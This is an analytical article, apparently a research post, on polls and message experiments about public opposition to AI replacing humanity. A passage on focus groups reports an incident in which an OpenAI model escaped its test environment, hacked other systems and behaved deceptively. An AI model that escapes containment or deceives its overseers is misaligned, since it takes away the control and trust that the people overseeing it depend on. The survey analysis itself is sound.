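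Some respondents might hide the view even in an anonymous survey. Pollsters sometimes address this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of how many people agree with it. This method is far too imprecise here. If 5% of 1,000 people admitted to the view when asked directly, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. A list experiment would need tens of thousands of respondents to match that. It would be more practical to ask people how many of their close colleagues hold the view, because they wouldn't have to reveal their own, although they would sometimes guess wrong.

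Because the survey would be anonymous, it wouldn't show what Page or Musk thinks. To learn that, an interviewer would have to ask them the second and fourth questions and publish their full answers.

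## What polls show about public rejection of replacement

Pollsters could probably test Torres's claim that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence, but none seems to have published the results of asking people outright whether AI should succeed humanity, or whether it would be bad if it did.

Successionists accept both that AI will take over as the leading form of intelligence and that humans may die out. Researchers have asked the public about these only separately. Psychologists have asked how bad human extinction would be without mentioning a possible successor, and pollsters have asked whether humans should stay in control of AI without mentioning that humans might otherwise die out. Most people's answers seem to count against successionism, but a successionist could often give the same answers. Faggella, for example, wouldn't want humanity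 to vanish and leave nothing behind, and he doesn't trust companies racing each other to build a worthy successor.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the most direct question about extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. These university researchers asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. The 2024 version stated that no human being would ever live again.

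| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

About two-thirds of respondents said extinction would be bad. The samples are small and come from online panels, so they give only a rough idea of what Americans think, and 143 people are too few to show much about opinion in China. Still, the three results are similar.

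These results can also be compared with Critch's guess that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. About 7% of these Americans said extinction would be good, though that isn't the same as being willing to cause it. But if a survey found that 7% of AI developers thought extinction would be good, campaigners couldn't present that view as peculiar to the industry.

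The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, violate our duty to protect future generations, and hurt the people who died. Most participants were imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering.

Successionists picture human extinction differently. Sutton thinks our understanding can continue without us, so progress would not be lost. Shiller imagines a gradual decline in which nobody is forced to die, so there need not be much pain. Hanson would even say that there would still be future generations, because he considers AIs our descendants. Someone who believed all of this would lose their main reasons for calling extinction bad. But Coleman and colleagues found that participants on average still thought a painless extinction would be bad, although less bad than a painful one, so the public's objection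 is not only about suffering. It is unknown whether people would still object if they were promised that AIs would carry on our work.

An older study shows how much the answers depend on what people imagine. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from students at Oxford. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said it would be bad. That is higher than the later figures, perhaps because people who would have said "neither" had to pick a side.

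Their main experiment adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It worked like this:

1. Participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody.
2. They ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and everybody dying last.
3. Those who did so then said which difference was greater in terms of badness: the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% dying and everybody dying.

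If only deaths matter, the step from nobody dying to 80% dying is much larger than the step from 80% to everybody. But only the second step makes it impossible for humanity to recover. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must care a lot about humanity's future, and not only about the people killed. The researchers describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers then changed the story for some participants. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the usual order.

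| What participants read | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with a reminder to think about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| If humanity survives, it goes on to a far better world without war or crime | 77% | 67% |
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |

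Without prompting, most people react to the deaths, and fewer than a quarter see the end of the species as the greater loss. This is awkward for campaigners who oppose replacement itself. People who hear that AI might replace humanity probably think first about people dying, and a successionist can reply that nobody needs to be killed.

The version in which people become unable to have children is closest to Shiller's picture, because humanity dies out without anyone being killed. Twice as many people in Britain saw total extinction as the greater loss in this version. The American increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. This version still differs from Shiller's picture, because the people in it didn't choose to stop having children and had no artificial offspring.

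The version with the better world had the largest effect, with participants caring much more about extinction when it meant missing a wonderful future. Both sides of the successionism debate could cite this result. Campaigners would say that participants wanted humanity to have that future, while successionists would say that participants wanted the future to happen and that artificial beings could live it. Schubert and colleagues can't settle which interpretation is right, because everyone in their better world is human and they told participants that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever, which successionists deny.

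Neither study tests replacement by AI. A test would need another version of the story, in which humans die out and conscious AIs go on to live in the better world.

Schubert and colleagues also gave the task to 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. The sample was tiny and recruited through a newsletter and social media groups, but the gap between 86% and about 20% is very large. People who campaign against extinction may find the loss of humanity's future so obvious that they forget to explain it.

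Thinking that extinction is bad also doesn't mean giving it priority. In 2022, 63% of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when the 2024 sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transport and car crashes. (Voters rank AI low among political issues too.)

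A further experiment with 1,000 Americans did not shift that ranking. The researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for human extinction, a median chance of 9.5% compared with 20% among the others. But they gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did.

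### Keeping humans in control

The most reliable evidence on public support for human control of AI is a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that they interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel designed to represent the whole population. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans.

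These respondents were selective about which goals they called important, though they could easily have endorsed them all. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half called promoting technological innovation important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. Protecting workers rated about as high as keeping AI under human control. Someone who wants AI kept under human control doesn't want it to take over, so the poll is good evidence that most Americans reject at least that part of successionism, for now.

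The poll result doesn't show what respondents were picturing. One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*. His answer to a question about human control may have come from either worry, or both.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked about control more pointedly in the poll it published with its declaration. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19–20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. By 77% to 11%, voters preferred keeping AI under human control to giving it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. FLI sensibly gave less weight to people who did badly on attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist.

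In the same poll, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This was the lowest level of agreement for any principle that FLI reports testing this way, while 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. But only 9% disagreed with the prohibition, and most of the rest seem to have had no firm view.

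The people in the 69%, like the declaration's signers, may disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's summary of an earlier FLI survey reports that 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that they can make superhuman AI safe and keep it under control, or never to build it. MIRI holds the first position and Torres the second, and this figure also doesn't show how many people hold each.

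Many respondents also knew little about AI. In the full results of the earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes Americans' knowledge of AI as broad but not deep. Fewer than half could correctly judge whether AI can deceive people. People can reasonably want a dangerous technology controlled without understanding it, but those who know little about a subject are more likely to change their answers when they hear a new argument.

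People can want humans to stay in charge and still care about AIs. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes the AIMS survey, a repeated study of Americans' views on AI and morality. Participants tended to support basic protections for AIs that could have feelings, though not strongly enough to join a demonstration for them. They showed more moral concern than the researchers or a group of forecasters had predicted. Many people may therefore accept the successionists' premise that machine minds could matter without accepting that machines should replace humanity.

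Some evidence points the other way. Beliefnet reports a poll promoted by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, in which 40% of voters aged 18 to 24 supported giving AI control over the military. Donald Kendal of the institute blamed young people's disillusionment with existing institutions. One surprising result from a group with a message to promote is weak evidence, and support would depend heavily on whether the question mentioned a benefit, such as fewer deaths in war. Still, some people might hand over power because they think badly of the humans who hold it now, without having any view about the moral worth of machines.

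### Six promises in one answer

FLI's most quotable result is the 80% to 10% by which voters preferred its pro-human vision of AI to fast, lightly regulated development. To choose that vision, a voter had to accept a package:

- AI serves people and doesn't replace them.
- Humans stay in charge.
- Society prevents concentrations of power.
- Children and relationships are protected.
- Privacy rights are strong.
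- Companies are accountable for harm.

If 30% of voters cared mainly about children, 20% about privacy, 20% about the power of large companies and 10% about AI replacing people, and all of them chose the package, FLI would get its 80%, although only one voter in ten was thinking about replacement. FLI would get the same 80% if all of those voters cared only about replacement.

FLI also tested several of the promises separately, each against an argument for giving companies more freedom. Human control won by 77% to 11%, protecting children and families by 73% to 15%, legal responsibility for harm by 72% to 15%, and preventing monopolies by 69% to 16%. The full package did better than any single promise, so bundling probably helped a little. But the individual promises were also popular, so the overall result was not just a trick of wording.

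None of those separate questions was about replacing humanity. The closest was the one on families, in which voters chose the view that AI should not replace meaningful relationships with family, friends, faith and community. Successionists could agree with that, since someone can accept AI succeeding humanity in the distant future and still not want AI to raise their children.

The losing option matters as much as the winning one. Respondents who want humans firmly in charge but expect heavy rules to favour the biggest companies have no good answer to choose, because one option combines human control with strict regulation and the other offers light regulation without mentioning human control.

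Researchers at Rutgers University asked a plainer question in an online survey of 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation. That 34-point lead is about half the 70-point lead in FLI's poll. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because Rutgers surveyed all adults instead of likely voters and did so five months later. Both polls show a clear majority for regulation, but the Rutgers result is a better guide to how many people would disagree.

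FLI could fix the problem by showing each voter a random selection of the promises. If selections that included the promise not to replace people won by a larger margin than selections without it, the difference would show how much support that promise added.

### Fear and trust

Many campaigners point to public fear of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the level of concern.

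The 73% who said they were concerned about a threat to human survival presumably want humans to survive, which is indirect evidence that the public rejects successionism. The answers of the 25% who were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, are not evidence of support for it, because most of them may not believe in the threat.

People's forecasts are even weaker evidence of what they want. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 47.9% of participants agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Neither result measures whether people would object to that outcome, though they presumably would.

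The forecasts are also unreliable. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for the percentage chance of human extinction this century from any cause, the median answer was 5%. That is hard to reconcile with nearly half the public saying extinction by AI is likely. The AI question had no time limit, which explains part of the gap. The question format probably explains more, because people tend to agree with a statement when asked if they do, whereas giving a percentage requires them to think about how likely the event is.

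The AIMS results may show the same habit. In that survey, 47.9% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both. FLI's question about prohibiting superintelligence also asked for agreement with a statement, so its 69% is probably a little too high.

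Some statements are so mild that almost nobody could reject them. AI Impacts, which keeps a list of American polls on AI, includes one in which 91% agreed that AI is a technology that requires careful management. Quinnipiac asked a similarly mild question and found that 91% think it is important to establish guardrails for AI. Its question about independent safety standards is better because it mentioned a possible drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported such standards even if they slowed AI development, and 9% opposed them.

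Rating scales have a different problem. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale where lower numbers are more negative, "destroys humanity" scored −43, milder than "knows everything about me" at −47 and "reduces our need for interpersonal relationships" at −49. Respondents surely thought the destruction of humanity would be worse than a loss of privacy, but they also thought it was unlikely, and probably gave it a milder rating because they didn't take it seriously. To find out how bad people think replacement would be, a pollster has to tell them to suppose that it happens.

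Participants rated criminal misuse of AI most negatively, at −66, and also thought it quite likely. Americans have similar priorities. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so.

The answers don't neatly separate harm by people using AI from harm by AI itself, so they may be less discouraging than they look for anyone whose message is that AI will replace us. Most people who don't want to be succeeded would see a technologist who deliberately built a successor species as a human using AI to harm humanity. Respondents were probably thinking of fraudsters, terrorists and hostile governments, but a public that worries more about people than about machines may also be ready to worry about AI developers.

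In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had not much). Only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) asked a broader question, whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Only 27% trusted them a lot or to some extent, down from 31% in 2025, and trust fell especially sharply among adults under 30.

Low trust supports the consent argument, because people are unlikely to want executives they distrust deciding for the whole species. It doesn't show that the public accepts the motive argument. People can distrust AI executives because of jobs, electricity bills, politics or the behaviour of social media companies, and most have probably never heard of Sutton. Quotations from successionists may therefore add little to the distrust that three-quarters of Americans already feel.

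### Too fast, slower or stopped

Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development more often than about anything else in this debate, which makes it easier to compare the effects of different wordings. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives results from 2023. Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC all asked similar questions this year.

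| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | not given | 2% | not given |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

The increase since 2023 is probably real, because all three polls from 2026 are well above the earlier figure. The differences within 2026 are harder to interpret. Between Pew's poll and AP-NORC's, the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, while the share who thought the pace was about right rose by eight points and the share who thought it too slow rose by six. This could be a real swing towards optimism, or people without an opinion may just have picked one of the other answers. In Pew's poll, 16% said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which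 leaves almost nobody without an opinion. Excluding the unsure from both polls would make concern appear to fall from 75% to about 65%, though it may not have changed.

The wording of a poll question can affect the results more than three years of news. In 2023, 49% of AIMS participants said that AI development was too fast. That same year, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of Americans preferred slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Someone who thinks the present pace is acceptable can still prefer slowing down to speeding up.

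Answers to questions about a pause have varied less. In June 2023, 56% of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 20% opposed it. When other researchers described the proposal to Americans in more neutral terms that spring, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. The neutral wording cut the lead from 36 points to 26, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in every group the researchers looked at, although men were about one and a half times as likely as women to be opposed.

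Poll answers change most when people are offered a milder option. In FLI's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of people backed an immediate pause after reading a short description of expert-level and superhuman AI and answering questions about the benefits and risks. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

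Many people who say yes to a pause would therefore probably settle for less. PauseAI and FLI can truthfully say that most Americans support a pause when asked about it on its own, and their opponents can truthfully say that most don't choose to stop when they can choose to slow down. Neither result measures opinion about replacement, because someone might want to slow down to protect jobs, and someone horrified by the idea of AI heirs might think such heirs are too far off to justify stopping now.

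The pace of AI may also be becoming a partisan issue. At the end of May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the figures were 76% and 54%, according to Labow. Donald Trump has argued against slowing down, saying it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. The two polls used different methods, which may explain part of the change. Voters in both parties still gave similar answers about keeping AI under human control.

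## Whether telling people "they want to replace you" changes minds

Most Americans already want humans to stay in control of AI, so campaigners who quote successionists can expect many people to agree with them. But they also want indifferent people to start supporting regulation, and supporters to care enough to vote or write to a legislator. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of whether successionist quotations, or the bare claim that AI's builders want to replace us, have either effect. The closest tests concern job losses, catastrophes and ordinary political rhetoric about AI.

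### Why agreement isn't persuasion

Suppose 750 of 1,000 voters polled agree with the sentence "AI companies shouldn't replace humanity." The sentence might have persuaded hundreds of them, but more likely nearly all of the 750 already thought so. The poll doesn't show which, because nobody knows what the voters would have said without reading the sentence. The same limit applies to the 80% to 10% preference for a pro-human vision in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026).

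Support can also rise when the pollster changes the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% chose to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. A campaigner who offered the alternative with safety rules before a campaign and the one without rules afterwards could report a 19-point gain without having persuaded anybody.

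Asking people whether a message changed their minds doesn't reliably show whether it did. Wilson, who argues that AI safety needs a mass movement, ran a pilot in which 79% of participants said that three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. But people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and they often misremember what they thought before. Surveying people before and after is better, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at a Harvard book talk. Even so, people who attend a talk on AI risk are unusual, and a before-and-after survey has no comparison group that missed the talk.

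A randomised message test supplies the comparison:

1. Researchers recruit a large number of people and use a lottery to divide them into groups, called arms.
2. One arm reads the message. Another reads nothing, or something irrelevant.
3. Everyone answers the same questions.
4. The difference between the arms is the effect of the message, give or take chance.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and existing opinions. If 60% of the people who read nothing support a new law and 64% of those who read the message do, the message probably produced a net gain of about four supporters per hundred readers.

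### Five quotations without names

The best-known test of real quotations about AI comes from the Institute for Family Studies. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them unattributed statements by five public figures in random order.

| Speaker | What the quotation says | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment and a reverence for life | 60% | not given |
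| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% | not given |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

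None of these quotations is successionist. Andreessen's is the most enthusiastic, but he says we owe AI "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future", so he has human beneficiaries in mind. It is a pity that Toscano's survey did not include a successionist quotation, because he made his accusation of a "transhumanist project" two months later, and the survey could have measured how voters react to someone who actually wants humanity replaced.

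The quotations also differ in too many ways to tell why one did better than another. The Pope asks developers to be good, which is hard to object to, while Andreessen makes a sweeping claim about the history of civilisation.

People may have been recognising opinions they already held. Earlier in the survey, 29% of respondents had called AI intriguing or exciting, and 32% then agreed with Andreessen. Toscano and Stone take the similarity as a sign that most respondents were paying attention. The two figures would also be similar if the quotation had persuaded hardly anyone.

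Removing the names lets researchers measure what people think of an idea separately from their feelings about the speaker. That is sensible for quotations from the Pope and a Republican senator, but it would be a poor way to test successionist quotations, because campaigners use those as evidence about particular people. Readers learn more about the danger if they know that someone who would accept human extinction controls an AI company than if they know only that such a person exists. Names can also weaken a quotation if the speaker, like Sutton, has little power.

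Attaching a politician's name to an AI policy doesn't always divide voters by party. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people about views that Donald Trump and his allies had expressed. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that 48% of Trump's voters and 48% of Joe Biden's wanted a second Trump administration to put protecting Americans from AI ahead of beating China. Only 33% of Trump's voters wanted to ease regulations on power generation for AI, although Trump had recently complained about those regulations. Trump has since returned to office, and his voters may follow him more closely now.

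Toscano and Stone also ran a true experiment, separate from the quotations. Each respondent considered one candidate for Congress, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children;
- limiting the states' power to regulate AI;
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres.

Respondents were given a randomly chosen combination and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. In the states that Trump won by the largest margins, Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation lost support among voters on both sides.

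Because of the lottery, the positions themselves must have caused most of these differences. But Toscano and Stone rightly warn that people's reports about changing their votes deserve "a grain of salt", since people can say in a survey that they would desert their party without having to do it. The experiment also measured whether voters reward a candidate for holding a position, not whether an argument persuades them to adopt it. A campaigner could use the experiment to reassure a nervous legislator about child safety, but it gives no reason to think that attacking executives as successionists would help.

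### What random assignment has found

The largest relevant experiment is about AI and the economy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) publicly registered their plan and then surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each person was randomly assigned to read either nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician said that AI and automation would eliminate jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician promised new jobs and higher productivity. The balanced statement combined the two.

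Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a large effect for three paragraphs of text. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Of the people who had read nothing, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, even though it had made more people want government action. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of the whole sample actually signed a petition.

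The effect on opinions didn't last either. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences between the arms. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the original effects at full strength, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. A lot had also happened in between, including Trump's election and the collapse of the German government.

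A successionist quotation might do better. The researchers point out that new information tends to stay with people longer than a message that only brings a subject to mind. Most people have heard that AI might take jobs, but few have heard that a winner of computing's highest prize says we shouldn't resist being succeeded by AI. But participants in the experiment had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they had to read it more carefully than people usually read a campaign leaflet.

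Adding frightening detail may do little to raise people's concern about AI. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports an experiment from October 2025 in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. About half read a one-sentence definition of each problem. The rest also read a longer description with examples, and the one on superintelligence ended with the possible death of all life on Earth. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference could easily have been chance. Many participants may already have been too worried for their ratings to rise much, and a study this small can miss a modest effect.

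Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* comes closer to the language of "they want to replace you". Blue Rose, a polling firm that works with Democrats, combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. It found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages about other topics did.

In Blue Rose's sample script, the speaker says that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations want to keep all the profits. The speaker then promises viewers a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing, and ends by attacking people who say the country can't afford it: "They work for the bots. We work for you."

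Like the successionist charge, that last line is an accusation that powerful people are siding with machines against humans. But the villains in the script want money, and nothing suggests they would be happy to see humanity replaced. The script also includes an offer to protect incomes of up to $250,000, so nobody can tell how much of its appeal comes from the accusation and how much from the offer. A viewer could also come to like the Democrats more without changing her mind about regulating AI.

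### Jobs, children, extinction and distrust

Campaigners have argued about which theme works best, often without data. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, one participant proposes a message that opposes transhumanism in general and presents the desire to "play God" as the core problem. Another replies that people who moralise loudly aren't typical voters, and suggests comparing that message with "It's going to take your job, personally".

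*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made roughly this comparison. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they couldn't rate everything highly.

Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

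The result counts against leading with extinction, but the method has limits. The study had no control group that read no message, so it ranks the messages without showing that any of them changed people's minds. A message that ranked last could still persuade people if the others were strong. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and without it that theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its remaining messages as best about as often as worst.

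Successionism was not one of the six themes. Existential risk is the closest, but an accident that kills everyone lacks the villain that a successionist quotation provides. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

When Blue Rose asked about leaders in government and technology who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, 67% of respondents distrusted the statement and 26% trusted it. People who don't believe executives' reassurances may not believe their warnings either, which could weaken the case for quoting executives against themselves. This mattered in focus groups last summer.

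Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, in which people turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

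Engagious made other changes between the rounds. In the August script, it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious reports no numbers for any of this, and focus groups are small. Still, the difference was large enough to notice, and it suggests that campaigners should use an incident rather than a quotation when they have the choice.

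The executives' warnings failed, but successionist remarks may still change minds. A warning from Altman persuades only listeners who trust him, whereas a successionist remark works by giving listeners a reason to distrust the speaker, which many conservatives may be ready to do. If so, the audience that dismissed the warnings could be the most receptive to the quotations, though nobody has tested this.

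Campaigners don't have to persuade people that one worry matters more than another. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,818 Americans how far they agreed with several positions on AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.2 for the statement that AI poses a significant danger and −0.3 for a call to accelerate AI. Half of the respondents saw a statement that only expressed concern about bias and privacy, and their agreement averaged 1.4. The other half saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers, and the average fell to 1.0. People who worried about one kind of harm also tended to worry about the others. A campaigner who tells a nurse that worrying about her job distracts from humanity's survival would probably lose her support and gain nothing.

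### Believing the danger without giving it priority

Even a message that convinces people may not affect how they vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of them, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

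A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely therefore called AI a top issue, barely more than among voters in general. Rounding makes this figure imprecise, but persuading more people that extinction is likely would probably do little by itself to make AI a higher priority for voters.

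The ranking depends partly on how many issues a pollster lists and how many choices people get. Blue Rose placed AI 29th out of 39 issues early in 2026. Yet Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* notes that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, and that no issue had gained more importance over the previous year.

Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once people feel the effects of AI. He compares it with abortion, where polls barely showed how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The August focus groups' reaction to the OpenAI incident fits this pattern on a small scale. Successionist quotations, by contrast, usually concern a distant future, and no successor species has yet harmed anyone.

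### How the message could backfire

The most likely problem is that people won't believe the quotation. The conservatives who doubted Musk and Altman were hearing the fairly simple claim that a powerful technology could go badly wrong. The claim that a respected scientist wouldn't mind if machines replaced us is much stranger, and his reasons make it stranger still. Successionists usually start from the idea that machine minds could matter morally, but the participants in Travis M.'s study were far less concerned about AI suffering than about any of the other 15 problems. Some listeners will assume that the quotation is a joke or a fake. Campaigners can reduce this risk by showing a video of the speaker, which they can do for Sutton but not for Page.

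Associations with science fiction may do less damage than campaigners fear. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots make the subject seem like a film. But participants in the August focus groups mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* while becoming more worried, perhaps because they had just heard about a real event.

"They want to replace you" can also sound like a conspiracy theory. It has an unnamed "they" and a hidden plan, and it resembles the slogan of an actual one. The "great replacement" is a racist theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration, and in 2017 white nationalists in Charlottesville, Virginia, chanted "You will not replace us". No published test seems to show whether listeners make the connection. A campaigner can avoid it by naming the speaker and quoting what he said, which is fairer anyway. (*The Pro-Human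 AI Declaration* speaks of a "race to replace", which is also less personal, though it covers jobs as well as the species.)

Fatalism is a particular risk with Sutton, because he says that succession is inevitable. Someone who believes him may be horrified and still see no point in writing to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related argument from psychology, that people reminded of death tend to defend the beliefs they already have and dismiss the message. But the researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, more people wanted intervention but no more were willing to sign a petition. That result is consistent with fatalism, but equally consistent with most people disliking petitions.

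The same experiment provides the best evidence against a backlash. Optimists who read the pessimistic statement accounted for most of the increase in worry about job losses, whereas a backlash would have made them less worried. Overall, the statements moved people towards the middle, although they pushed some groups further apart, including people over 65 and people whose work is highly exposed to AI.

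### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test needs at least four arms, because it is too easy for a message to do better than no message at all. Campaigners have to choose between messages, so they need to know whether successionist quotations work better than the alternatives.

| Arm | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No message | A passage on an unrelated subject |
| Danger warning | AI scientists saying that AI could kill everyone by accident |
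| Job loss | AI executives predicting that AI will do most people's work |
| Successionist quotation | AI researchers or executives saying that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity |

The passages should be equally long and well written, and should name speakers of similar standing. Each arm should use several quotations, so that one clumsy sentence can't ruin its result, as the therapist line did for mental health. Half of the participants in the successionist arm should also read that few people in the industry seem to hold this view. If the quotations persuade only participants who don't read this, campaigners can't use them both honestly and effectively.

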